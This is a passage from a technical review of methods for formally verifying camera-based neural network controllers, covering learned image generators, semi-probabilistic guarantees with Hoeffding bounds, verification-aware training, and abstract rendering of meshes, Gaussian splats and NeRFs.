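| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
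| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is the most convincing. All the generators learned from the same collection of images, and the distilled GAN even had an advantage, because its training had included the test images. The large world model still had a 21% lower error with almost the same number of parameters. The table also shows that distilling the taxiing GAN cost little or no accuracy by these measures. (Akinwande and colleagues had to retrain the original GAN because its weights were not public.)

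The braking results are harder to interpret. The world models were trained on runs that Akinwande and colleagues recorded, and the test images came from the same set of recordings. The GANs' training images are not public and may show a somewhat different scene. The colour world model also received the true sun height for each test image, while the GANs' latent variables were fixed at the middle of their range. A GAN might have matched some images better with other latent values.

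Only the colour braking model has a named physical latent variable. For the other models, the team also fixed the latent values at the middle of the box. Most of the table therefore compares one image per state and does not test whether changing the latent variables produces the right variation. It does suggest that learning to reproduce recorded images works better here than adversarial training, with or without latent variables. Some of the deterministic model's advantage over a GAN may therefore come from the training method.

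A low average error also does not guarantee that the controller gives the right commands. Julian and colleagues drove the simulated aircraft too far from the centreline with worst-case noise of 0.028 per pixel, and the best taxiing generator has a slightly larger typical error of 0.032. Ordinary errors are usually much less harmful than noise chosen to mislead a network, but the proof cannot distinguish between the two.

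### Diffusion models

Diffusion models produce some of the best generated images, so they might seem an obvious replacement for GANs. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, tried one on aircraft taxiing images from X-Plane. Their main generator is a conditional GAN with ten noise variables, each between −1 and 1. The diffusion version is

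g(s, z) = ψ(z) − φ(s, ψ(z))

where ψ expands a short latent vector z into a full-sized noisy image, and φ estimates the noise to subtract. The team trained controllers with each generator. Those trained with the GAN kept the aircraft closer to the centreline in simulated runs and had higher proven lower bounds on the probability of staying safe.

This is limited evidence against diffusion. Both the controllers and the generators differed, so the result doesn't separate image quality from ease of verification. As written, the formula also removes all the noise in a single pass. Diffusion models normally need many passes to produce sharp images, because a single estimate from pure noise tends towards an average of the possible images.

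Using many passes would make a proof much harder. In the standard procedure described in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026), every step also adds new random noise. With 50 steps, an image of 8 by 16 pixels could involve 50 × 128 = 6,400 noise values, compared with two latent variables in the taxiing GAN. The noise is normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so an engineer would also have to choose where to cut it off.

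Some samplers add noise only at the start, which would leave 128 noise values, but the verifier would still have to propagate bounds on them through 50 copies of a large network. If each copy widened the bounds by 10%, the final bounds would be about 117 times as wide as the initial ones. The verifier would have to repeat this at every step of the control loop, because each step uses a new image. A GAN or a decoder runs once per image, so its bounds widen over far fewer layers.

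### Does the missing variation matter?

Geng and colleagues measured how tight their bounds were and how closely their images matched on average. Neither measure can show whether a generator has left out something important, and average error can even be lower for the generator that leaves out more.

Suppose that a patch of road has grey level 150 in sunlight and 100 in shade, and that half the images show each. A state-only decoder that minimises squared error will output 125, which appears in none of the images, and its RMSE will be 25. A second generator, with a noise variable, outputs 100 or 150 at random. It is right half the time and wrong by 50 levels the other half, so its RMSE is about 35. The second generator scores worse even though it can produce both real grey levels. A third generator that receives the true lighting as an input has zero error.

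A controller might work well at grey levels 125 and 150 but fail at 100. A proof with the state-only decoder would then succeed, even though the car could crash in the shade. The control-consistency loss doesn't prevent this, because a single image can't reproduce two different commands. The loss can only push the decoder towards a compromise between them.

TaxiNet's failures in dim light and shadow suggest this is a practical problem. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly under large changes in lighting or against cluttered backgrounds. A deterministic model seems a poor choice for a runway, where the light changes, though a good one for a factory camera under fixed lighting.

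Naming the latent variables solves only part of the problem, because the proof covers only the named quantities. The colour braking model varies the sun's height, but not its compass direction, the rain or the appearance of the vehicle ahead. As the TaxiNet tests showed, an engineer can't easily guess which quantities to include. Unnamed noise variables could capture an unexpected quantity if it varies in the training images, but nobody could then say how much of that variation the latent box includes. A low average error does not measure this coverage.

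The colour braking model could be used to test the dispute directly, at least for sunlight. With the sun fixed at one height, the model becomes a deterministic generator. One could verify as many cells as possible with this version, then let the sun's height vary and search the verified cells for collisions. If the search found none, leaving out the sun's height would probably have done little harm for that controller. Any collision would be in a cell that was verified as safe only because the sun's height was fixed.

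## Can a controller be trained so that such proofs succeed?

The closed-loop proofs described so far check a fixed controller. When a proof fails, engineers can improve the verifier, change the generator or retrain the controller. Wu and colleagues similarly retrained their digit classifier on images from a learned model of the change, which made it easier to certify. Ma and colleagues extend this idea to whole control loops. They add the verifier's bounds to the training loss, so the controller learns to steer well and to be easy to verify.

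Their main example is lane keeping. Ma's 2024 master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following*, had already taken a similar approach in the CARLA simulator. It combined a lane detector with a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then used a generator to make the system verifiable.

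In the later study, the state consists of the car's distance d from the lane centre and its heading error θ, and the generator also receives the car's position on the map. The car is safe over a *horizon* of K steps if |d| stays within a limit β from the start to step K. For CARLA, β is 1 m.

### Sampled starts, every latent value

The taxiing and braking proofs divide the state space into cells and try to verify each one. Ma and colleagues instead draw individual starting states at random. For each starting state s₀, the verifier encloses a sequence of sets:

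S₀ = {s₀}

S_{t+1} = { f(s, C(g(s, z))) : s in S_t, z in the latent box }

The start counts as verified if all the sets from S₀ to S_K lie within the limits. (The formal definition also adds a margin around each generated image, which a theorem uses to extend the result to real images.)

Ma and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *semi-probabilistic*. It is statistical about starting states, because the verifier checks only a sample of them, but it covers every sequence of latent values for each sampled start. If one sequence in a billion takes the car out of its lane, random simulation would almost certainly miss it, but the verifier could not prove that start safe.

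Ma and colleagues treat starting states and visual conditions differently because starting states are easier to sample. Recorded driving data, labelled with the vehicle's position, can show where cars tend to be in their lanes. Nobody has a comparable way to sample all the light, weather and road surfaces a camera may encounter.

Sampling also avoids the growth of the grid, because the number of random starts needed for a given statistical precision does not depend on the number of state variables. A drone's position and orientation are described by six variables, so a grid with 100 intervals per variable would have 10¹² cells.

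The proof covers an unusually large latent box, the full range from −1 to 1 on which the generator was trained. Narrowing all ten latent variables to the taxiing proof's range of −0.8 to 0.8 would leave only about 11% of the box's volume.

### What 2,000 starts can prove

Suppose the verifier succeeds for V of N independent random starts. The true share p of verifiable starts is unknown, but Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample is likely to be from it:

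Pr( |V/N − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With confidence of at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05. The deduction is √(ln 40 / 4,000) = √(3.689/4,000) ≈ 0.030. If the verifier succeeds for 1,900 starts, at least 92.0% of all starts are safe over the horizon, with 95% confidence. Even if it succeeds for all 2,000, the bound is only 97.0%.

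This ceiling comes from the inequality rather than the controller. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any value of p and is loose when p is close to 1. If every start in the sample is verified, a direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. The chance of such a sample is p²⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% whenever p is less than 0.9985. The same 2,000 proofs would therefore support a bound of 99.85%.

| Starts, all verified | Hoeffding bound | Direct bound |
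|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.9% | 99.40% |
| 2,000 | 97.0% | 99.85% |
| 20,000 | 99.0% | 99.985% |

Hoeffding's deduction does have one advantage when results are plotted for many horizons, which is that the 95% confidence applies to the whole curve, not just to one point. This is because a start verified for 20 steps is also verified for ten, and for results nested in this way a related theorem, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives the same deduction for all horizons at once.

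The guarantee holds only if the starts are independent draws from the situations in which the controller will be switched on. Successive frames of a driving recording are not independent, because a car that is left of centre in one frame is usually left of centre in the next. The sample must also be new, because the formula would no longer apply if engineers kept retraining the controller until it did well on the same 2,000 starts.

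The bound also gives little information about a long drive. After K steps, the car's possible states are distributed differently from the starting states, so the same percentage may not hold for the next K steps. The taxiing proof by Katz and colleagues has no time limit, but it requires analysing the whole grid.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

Training begins with an ordinary controller that already drives well. For lane keeping, this *anchor controller* learns to imitate a PID controller, a standard handwritten rule that steers according to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Safety training then adjusts the network to minimise

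L = λ₁ L_perf + λ₂ L_safety

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two terms. The performance term L_perf penalises commands that differ from the desired ones. The safety term uses the lower bound l and upper bound u that the verifier computes for the car's distance from the lane centre over K steps:

L_safety = (|l| + |u|) / (K − 1)

For example, if the bounds over 11 steps are −0.6 m and 0.9 m, the loss is 1.5/10 = 0.15. Bounds of −0.3 m and 0.4 m would reduce it to 0.07. The loss also penalises a narrow set far from the centre, so bounds of 0.7 m and 0.9 m give 0.16.

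The verifier α,β-CROWN calculates these bounds from the network's weights using differentiable operations. Training can therefore calculate how a small change in each weight would move the bounds, then adjust the weights to bring the bounds closer to zero. Simulated runs alone could not provide this information, because they don't show how loose the verifier's bounds are.

Bounds can shrink because the controller reacts less to irrelevant changes in the image, which is a real improvement. They can also shrink because the network becomes easier to analyse, which may not improve the driving and can even favour worse steering. In the final verification, Ma and colleagues' procedure bounds the command before applying the dynamics, so it appears to lose the link between state and command that Cai and colleagues preserve by composition.

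Suppose a car starts at the lane centre and its controller removes a fixed share of the error at each step, while variation in the images moves the car by up to 1 cm either way. If the verifier bounds the state and the correction separately, the widths of the true and computed sets are:

| Error removed per step | True set, 20 steps | Computed set, 10 steps | Computed set, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
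| 30% | 0.07 m | 0.85 m | 12.6 m |
| 10% | 0.18 m | 0.32 m | 1.15 m |

The lane allows a width of 2 m. The 20-step proof succeeds only for the gentler controller, although the other one keeps the car closer to the centre. The performance term in the loss is meant to stop training from making the controller too gentle.

The example also suggests why training can't simply start with a long horizon. At 20 steps, the first controller's bounds are so wide that they barely narrow down where the car will be. Ma and colleagues therefore train for a short horizon first and lengthen it in stages, a form of *curriculum learning*. The idea comes from *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024), whose method, VSRL, also stores states that violate the safety limit or come close to it.

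Ma and colleagues keep a similar store of hard starting states. During a warm-up period, they move the starts with the highest safety loss from each training batch into the store and replace them with new random ones. Later batches take a fixed share of their starts from the store and the rest at random. Within the store, each start has the weight

w = exp(αη), with η = L_safety + max(0, |l| − β) + max(0, |u| − β)

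where α controls how strongly training favours the hardest cases. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 m and K = 11. A start with bounds of −0.3 m and 0.4 m has a weight of 1.15. One with bounds of −0.5 m and 1.6 m has a weight of 5.05, because it is also penalised for crossing the limit, so training selects it far more often.

This selection does not bias the final guarantee, which uses a separate random sample, but it may waste training effort. In the braking benchmark, about a third of the cells contain a start from which no controller could avoid a collision. If such starts filled the store, they would take up part of every batch without helping the controller learn. Ma and colleagues note that once the store is full, it stops changing if training fails to improve the starts in it.

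In the earlier work, VSRL also makes hard problems manageable by training several controllers and choosing among them by starting state. Each controller then needs a proof only for its own group of starting states. Ma's thesis also proposes several controllers for lane following. But a camera does not give the car's exact state, so the system would have to choose the controller from an image, and the proof would have to cover wrong choices.

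### Aircraft, cars and a drone

Ma and colleagues tested their method, SPVT, in four settings. All the images are greyscale.

| Setting | Images used to train the generator | Image size | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing, X-Plane | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | Within 12.5 m of the centreline |
| Lane keeping, CARLA | 20,000 from several towns | 8 × 16 | Within 1 m of the lane centre |
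| Lane keeping, 1:10-scale car | 400, after training on CARLA | 8 × 16 | Within 1 m of the lane centre |
| Drone flight, AirSim | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | Altitude 0.2 to 15 m, roll and pitch up to 69° |

Some of these requirements are weaker than they sound. In Katz and colleagues' taxiing study, the runway ends 10 m from the centreline, so an aircraft 12.5 m away would already have left it. The drone has to fly around an obstacle, but Ma and colleagues' safety properties concern only altitude and tilt, so a drone that flew level into the obstacle would satisfy them. The scale car's 1 m limit presumably refers to full-size distances, since a metre on the miniature track corresponds to 10 m on a real road.

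The limits also extend beyond the generator's training data. The CARLA images show the car up to 0.8 m from the lane centre, and the taxiing images show the aircraft up to 10 m from the centreline. In both cases, the outer fifth of the permitted range has no training images. A proof may include vehicle positions in this region, where the generator has to extrapolate.

Ma and colleagues compared SPVT with VSRL and two other methods for training safe controllers. RESPO repeatedly estimates which states can be reached safely. SAC-RCBF adds a layer based on a *control barrier function*, a mathematical condition on commands that is meant to keep the system inside a safe region.

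The researchers measured ordinary performance by running each controller for 200 steps from 100 random starts. In the three path-following tasks, a vehicle earns 1 point for each step on the centreline, and the reward falls steadily to 0 at the limit β. SPVT scored about as well as the other methods on these tasks, which suggests that safety training did not make the steering much too gentle. On the drone task, SPVT clearly outperformed all three other methods. VSRL failed entirely on that task because it has to verify the controller for every possible input, and each input is a 64 by 64 image with 4,096 pixels.

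For the safety guarantee, Ma and colleagues plot how the lower bound on the share of safe starts changes with the horizon, measured in steps. SPVT achieved significantly higher bounds than the baselines. With 2,000 starts, no bound can exceed 97.0%, and each can only stay level or fall as the horizon grows. The practical meaning of these bounds depends on how long each step lasts. Twenty steps take one second at 20 commands per second, but 20 seconds at one command per second. Over a very short horizon, many cars would stay in their lanes even if the controller did nothing.

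The comparison favours SPVT because SPVT's training minimises the same kind of bounds that the test uses. RESPO and SAC-RCBF train for safe behaviour, but a controller can behave safely and still have loose bounds, so their lower scores don't prove that their controllers leave the lane more often. Searching the unverified starts for failures, as Akinwande and colleagues did for braking, would show how much of the difference comes from unsafe behaviour rather than loose bounds.

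Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the small images are another limitation. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating images. It trains a network to extract a few useful quantities from high-resolution colour images, estimates how large the network's errors can be in each state, and designs a controller that tolerates those errors. This method handles much more detailed images, but the guarantee holds only if the error bounds are correct for the images the camera takes.

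### Could the controller come to suit the generator?

When engineers use a generator only to check a finished controller, the controller cannot have adapted to the generator's mistakes. But safety training adjusts the controller thousands of times to improve its results on generated images, which lets it adapt to those mistakes. A successful proof may then partly reflect peculiarities of the generated images.

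For example, suppose the generator always makes one corner pixel slightly brighter as the car moves left, although a real camera would record no such change. The controller could learn to steer by that pixel, which varies less with the latent values than the painted line does. The bounds would tighten and the proof would succeed, but on a real road the controller would lack some of the information it relies on.

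The taxiing generator has two state inputs and ten latent variables, so its images form a set of at most 12 dimensions within a 128-dimensional pixel space. The safety loss does not constrain what the controller does with images outside that set, and a camera's images will rarely fall exactly within it.

The performance term may not keep the controller tied to real images. Ma and colleagues describe the data for this stage of path following as 30,000 pairs of states and commands, without mentioning images, so the generator probably supplies the images here too. The anchor controller provides a good starting point, but the published loss does not require the controller to keep its original responses to recorded images.

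The scale-car experiment, which tested whether the training method transfers to a physical system, comes closest to addressing the objection. The car uses a front-facing camera to follow lanes in a physical miniature city. Ma and colleagues took 400 images there, labelled the car's state in each by hand, and used them to adapt the CARLA generator.

However, 400 images are few for this purpose. Spread evenly over 20 distances and 20 headings, they would provide only one image per combination, so they could not show how the scene varies while the car's distance and heading stay the same. Most of what the latent variables represent must therefore come from CARLA's simulated lighting and roads. Errors in the hand labels would also cause the generator to draw the lane slightly out of place, and the controller would then learn to correct for an offset that does not exist.

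The scale car's good driving score would be useful evidence if its camera supplied the images during the test runs. Ma and colleagues describe the runs in all the settings as simulated trajectories, so it is unclear whether it did. Even with real images, a good score over 100 runs would show only that any adaptation to the generator did little harm on that track, not that the verified bounds hold there. They also tested how closely the generators can reproduce held-out images, but that test does not measure how the controller responds to the images.

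A more direct test would compare the controller before and after safety training. For each held-out camera image, one could find the closest generated image for the same state and measure the difference between the two steering commands. If safety training made these differences larger, the controller would be adapting to the generator. One could also train the controller with one generator and verify it with a second trained on separate images, much as Fijalkow and Gupta used two GANs to check their digit scores. A large fall in the verified share would suggest the same problem, but this test could miss it if both generators had the same flaws.

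## Can a 3D scene model replace the learned generator?

A learned generator can draw a runway line in the wrong place, and a controller trained on its images may rely on the mistake. A *renderer* computes the image from a 3D model of the scene and the camera's *pose* (its position and direction), so it doesn't have to learn the geometry. If the scene model is accurate, the line appears where a camera in that pose would record it.

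A renderer normally turns one pose into one image, but a proof about a cell of states must cover every image from a continuous range of poses. *Abstract rendering* computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel's value that hold for every pose in the range. These bounds form an *abstract image*, which a verifier can pass through the controller.

### Scenes made of triangles

Graphics software usually describes objects as meshes of coloured triangles. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) verifies a drone in such scenes without computing any bounds on its network. In their camera model, a triangle's image depends only on which pixels its corners fall in. If the camera moves without any corner crossing into another pixel, the image and the network's command stay the same. The method divides space into *invariant regions*, which are sets of camera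 positions that produce identical images, and works out where the drone goes from each region.

These regions become tiny as the scene gains corners. The drone camera in the group's next study has a focal length of 35 mm and pixels about 0.5 mm wide, so one pixel covers about 15 cm at a distance of 10 m. With a single corner in view, the camera could move sideways by up to 15 cm before the picture changed. With 1,000 corners, one of them would move to a different pixel about every 0.15 mm of camera movement. The basic algorithm worked in scenes with around 100 triangles.

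*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces most of this exact division with abstract images called interval images. The paper's tool, CamVerif, computes the colours and distances that each triangle could contribute to each pixel. It ignores a triangle wherever another one is certainly nearer, then records the lowest and highest remaining colour values. For example, if a red triangle 10 m away always covers a pixel, a green one 20 m away has no effect on that pixel. If the red triangle covers the pixel from only some camera positions, the bounds have to include both colours.

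The tool uses these images to verify the full control loop. The network chooses one of a few directions, such as left, straight or right, and the vehicle then moves at a fixed velocity until the next image. α,β-CROWN determines which directions the network could choose for the abstract image. Each possible direction shifts the whole region of positions by a fixed amount, so the region doesn't widen as the reachable sets do in taxiing. If the network could choose several directions, the tool follows each in a separate branch. If a branch hits an object, the tool traces the collision back towards the start and divides the region into smaller pieces until it finds a real collision or rules one out.

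CamVerif proved safety for a road-following drone and for a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. Verification took 48 minutes for a scene with buildings and 5,187 edges, 36 hours for a warehouse with 50,376 edges, and 82 hours for a model of London streets with 68,400 edges. The earlier tool finished none of the scenes with more than 5,000 edges. But the proofs cover colour images of only 49 by 49 pixels and journeys of about 10 m or less, and the starting region in the buildings scene was a cube 1 cm wide. Five longer or harder runs had produced neither a proof nor a collision after 20 hours. The camera must also always point in the same direction, so the proofs cannot cover heading error, one of the two state variables in taxiing.

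### Moving the parts of a flat picture

Simpler scenes can be modeled with simpler geometry. NNLander-VeriF (Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) verifies a controller that lands an aircraft using a camera. According to Habeeb and colleagues, it represents the runway as a simple geometric shape in black and white pixels, and it can wrongly report that a controller is unsafe.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that NNLander-VeriF allows only one kind of change to the image, a rotation combined with a shift. Its method instead cuts the picture into parts and moves each one separately. The example is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The first link rotates by its joint angle, and the second rotates by its own angle and shifts to the end of the first. For each part, an existing tool called DeepG computes linear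 bounds on every pixel in terms of these movements. The method then layers the parts over the background and passes the bounds through the controller and the dynamics.

The team computed reachable sets for CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot from colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images for one time step took about 4 seconds for Pendulum and 26 for Acrobot. The sets remained useful for several steps but widened with time, particularly for Acrobot's second link. Larger images tended to give looser bounds, but some of the difference may come from the controllers, since each image size had its own.

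Estornell and colleagues object to learned generators because a set of generated images may not contain all the true ones. This objection seems right for CartPole and Pendulum, where Geng and colleagues trained a decoder to imitate the simulator's drawings and then had to measure its errors. A geometric model avoids those errors if it draws the parts exactly as the simulator does. A runway photographed from a moving aircraft is much harder to divide into flat parts, because nearby markings spread out and change shape as the aircraft approaches.

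### Gaussian splats

Engineers rarely have a detailed mesh of a real airport, but they can photograph the airport. *Gaussian splatting* reconstructs a scene from photographs as a large collection of blurred, semi-transparent ellipsoids called *splats*. Each splat has a centre, a shape, a colour and an opacity, which training adjusts until the rendered images match the photographs.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, developed the first method for computing abstract images of such scenes. Ordinary rendering finds the colour of a pixel u in four steps:

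1. Express each splat's centre and shape in the camera's coordinates. For a camera at t with rotation matrix R, a centre w becomes R(w − t).
2. Project the splat onto the picture. This gives a centre m, a 2 by 2 matrix S that describes the shape of the blurred spot, and the splat's depth d, its distance in front of the camera.
3. Calculate how strongly the splat affects the pixel, which is its *effective opacity* a = o · exp(−½ (u − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (u − m)), where o is the splat's own opacity.
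4. Blend the colours c of all the splats. Each splat contributes a·c, multiplied by (1 − a′) for every splat in front of it, where a′ is that splat's effective opacity.

If the pose can vary, every quantity that depends on it has a range of possible values. Li and colleagues' tool, AbstractSplat, bounds the result of each operation above and below with linear functions of the pose. Existing methods bound the first two steps well. The third is harder to bound because it inverts a matrix, and the fourth because it sorts the splats by depth.

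### Inverting an uncertain matrix

The usual formula for inverting a 2 by 2 matrix divides by its determinant. For a long, thin splat, the determinant is close to zero, so a small uncertainty in the shape becomes a large one in the inverse. In one splat that Li and colleagues examined, no entry of S varied by more than about 1%, but the computed range for the first entry of the inverse was 37.9 to 51.9.

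AbstractSplat avoids most of the division by expanding the inverse around a fixed matrix S₀ in the middle of the range:

S⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ (I + E + E² + …), where E = −(S − S₀) S₀⁻¹

If the size of E, written ‖E‖, is below 1, the terms after the k-th power add up to at most

‖S₀⁻¹‖ · ‖E‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖E‖)

The tool stops at k = 8 by default and adds this remainder to the bounds. With ‖E‖ = 0.5, the remainder is 0.4% of ‖S₀⁻¹‖. If ‖E‖ is too large, the tool divides the range of poses into smaller pieces. In a test on one uncertain matrix, the standard formula gave bounds with a total width of 1.22 and the expansion gave 0.70, while random sampling found a width of 0.66.

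Thin splats still loosen the bounds. When Li and colleagues retrained a scene with a penalty on thin splats, the bounds became much tighter. The proof then applies to a model that engineers have altered to make verification easier, as it does when a controller is trained to be easy to verify.

### One pixel with two splats

Sorting causes a different kind of error. Suppose a white splat with brightness 1 is always 1 m in front of a dark grey one with brightness 0.2, and the background is black. Over the camera's range, the white splat's effective opacity a₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and the grey splat's a₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The pixel's brightness is

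a₁ + 0.2(1 − a₁)a₂

This ranges from 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.724 when both opacities are lowest to 0.824 when both are highest.

If the camera can move forwards and backwards, the white splat may be 4 to 6 m away and the grey one 5 to 7 m. These ranges overlap, so a tool that bounds each depth separately can't determine which splat is in front. It has to allow either splat in each place, including the white one in both. Each place could then have an opacity of up to 0.8 and a brightness of up to 1. The upper bound becomes 0.8 + (1 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 1.28, which is brighter than white.

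AbstractSplat compares the splats in pairs instead of sorting them. It multiplies the contribution of splat i by

1 − aⱼ · [dᵢ > dⱼ]

for every splat j, where the bracket equals 1 if splat j is nearer and 0 otherwise. For a single image, this gives exactly the same result as sorting. For a range of poses, it has the advantage that both depths depend on the same camera position. Their difference is always 1 m, so the order is certain.

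| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, with a separate range for each place | 0.096 | 1.280 |
| Comparing pairs, with a separate range for each term | 0.716 | 0.836 |
| Comparing pairs, with linear bounds | 0.724 | 0.824 |
| True range | 0.724 | 0.824 |

The second method is slightly loose because it treats a₁ and 1 − a₁ as unrelated, whereas linear bounds preserve their relationship. Comparing pairs also helps when the order really can change, because it counts each splat only once. If either splat could be in front, separate ranges would give 0.296 to 0.920, while the true range is 0.400 to 0.824.

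A real pixel may blend many splats, each with a long chain of multiplications, and the small errors accumulate. Li and colleagues attribute most of their over-approximation to these multiplications. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of splats. The tool saves memory by processing the image in small tiles and the splats in batches, but this takes longer.

### How wide are the bounds?

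Li and colleagues measured the gap between the lower and upper bounds of each pixel as a distance in red, green and blue. This distance is 0 if the colour is certain and √3 ≈ 1.73 if the pixel could have any colour. For comparison, they rendered images from random poses in the same range and measured the gap between the lowest and highest values they found. Sampling can miss extremes, so the true gap lies between the two figures. The table shows some of their results, with lengths in scene units, nominally metres.

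| Scene | Pixels | Camera movement | Average gap, computed | Average gap, sampled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 72 × 72 | 2 sideways | 0.27 | 0.06 | 4 min |
| Pine trees | 72 × 72 | 10 sideways | 0.41 | 0.18 | 82 min |
| Lego bulldozer | 80 × 80 | 5.7° turn | 0.51 | 0.22 | 22 min |
| Airport | 160 × 160 | 0.5 in each direction | 0.64 | 0.07 | 20 min |
| Garden | 100 × 100 | 0.05 sideways | 1.10 | 0.08 | 5 min |
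| Tree stump | 200 × 200 | 0.002 in each direction | 0.12 | 0.01 | 10 min |

The method can handle large scenes, such as the airport with its 878,217 splats, but the bounds are often very loose. In the garden, a movement of 0.05 gives an average gap of 1.10 per pixel, about 14 times the sampled gap. Even the gap of 0.27 for the pine trees, if spread evenly over the three colours, is about 40 grey levels per colour, well beyond what typical image-classification benchmarks allow. Dividing the camera's range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. For the 10 m movement past the pine trees, going from 100 to 200 pieces reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

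The paper's main comparison is with CamVerif's abstract images of triangle meshes. Li and colleagues converted the mesh scenes to splats and report speed-ups of 2 to 14 times "while preserving precision". Their individual speed-ups range somewhat more widely, from about 1.3 times for one view of the pine trees to nearly 17 times for a view of the London streets. The claim about precision is only partly right. The splat method usually had a smaller gap in the worst pixel, but its average gap was never smaller than the mesh method's and in one case was nearly five times as large (0.24 against 0.05). The splat method also handles camera rotation, which the mesh method does not.

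### From abstract images to predictions

*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Li and colleagues' paper of the same main title, passes abstract images through neural networks, which the earlier paper did not do. It verifies an image classifier, an object detector and a network that estimates the camera's position relative to an object.

They also extended the method to *neural radiance fields*, or NeRFs, in which a network gives the colour and opacity of any point in space. The renderer samples points along the line of sight through each pixel and blends them. The points have a fixed order, so the calculation can start with the farthest point and work forwards:

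pixel ← a·c + (1 − a)·pixel

Each opacity a then appears in only one step of the calculation, which keeps the bounds tight. In an example with five points, this formula bounded the brightness between 0.826 and 0.926, while the ordinary formula gave bounds of 0.780 and 1.029. Sampled values ranged from 0.831 to 0.922.

For the classifier, the camera circled an object at a fixed distance and height. Ji and colleagues divided the circle into thin slices and tried to prove that the classifier was right throughout each slice.

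| Object | Scene model | Slices | Correct in samples | Proved correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Car | Splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 h |
| Truck | Splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Airplane | NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 h |
| Car | NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 h |

The proofs succeed for much of the circle, but only because the slices are so thin. In the first row, the camera is 40 m from the airplane, and each slice covers about 4 mm of movement. The slices must be this thin partly because the method bounds each pixel independently of its neighbours, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a white line one pixel wide moves from one pixel to the next as the camera shifts. Each of the two pixels can be light or dark, so the abstract image also includes a picture with two lines and a picture with none.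 Sets of pixel changes that can erase a line have the same problem on a larger scale. A proof that joins a learned generator to the controller can avoid it, because the line's position remains a shared variable all the way to the steering command.

All of these proofs concern single predictions. Ji and colleagues, whose slides describe the setting as open loop, leave control for future work, and no closed-loop proof over a splat scene seems to have appeared since. Computing time may be the reason. One cell of the taxiing grid is 0.17 m wide and 0.47° high, and covering it with slices as thin as those for the airplane would take roughly 3,500 slices. The whole grid would need about 58 million. At the airplane's rate of 1.1 seconds per slice, that is about two years of computing, although many processors could share the work.

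### What a scene model leaves out

A scene model has two advantages over a learned generator. Its inputs are positions and angles in physical units, so an engineer can check whether a proof applies by measuring where the camera is. It also can't draw the view from the left of the centreline when the aircraft is on the right, a mistake that a generator has to learn from examples to avoid.

The renderer needs the camera's complete pose, including its position along the runway. The taxiing generator doesn't take this position as an input, and its latent variables account for the differences between stretches of runway. Dividing the position into 128 intervals would raise the number of cells from 16,384 to about 2.1 million, but the runway markings would then pass the camera in their real order instead of changing arbitrarily.

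Correct geometry also doesn't guarantee accurate images. Ji and colleagues' image-quality scores for their splat scenes correspond to a typical pixel error of about 0.03 for the pine trees and 0.11 for the airport, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best taxiing generator that Akinwande and colleagues tested had an error of 0.032. The comparison is loose because that generator produces greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but a reconstructed scene can evidently match its source images less closely than a good generator does.

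The abstract image does not include this reconstruction error, and Ji and colleagues assume that the scene is accurate. Other researchers are working on ways to estimate the error. *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty in Gaussian Splatting for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) predicts each pixel's uncertainty from the differences between rendered images and photographs, and *QuantileGS* (2026) derives statistical bounds on colour errors. An engineer could widen the abstract image's bounds by such a margin, but for the airport, a margin of 0.11 would widen already loose bounds by about 29 grey levels on each side.

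The largest omission is variation in the scene itself. A basic splat scene has the light and shadows of the original photographs built into its colours, so it gives one image per pose, much like a deterministic generator. Li and colleagues showed that their method can also bound changes to the scene. They varied the redness of two trees, moved the trees by 1 m and changed their opacity. Ji and colleagues varied the hue and saturation of entire NeRF scenes. These parameters are interpretable, but changing every colour by the same rule does not reproduce the effect of moving the sun. Ji and colleagues also give each splat a single colour for all viewing directions, which leaves out the glare that moves across wet concrete as the camera moves.

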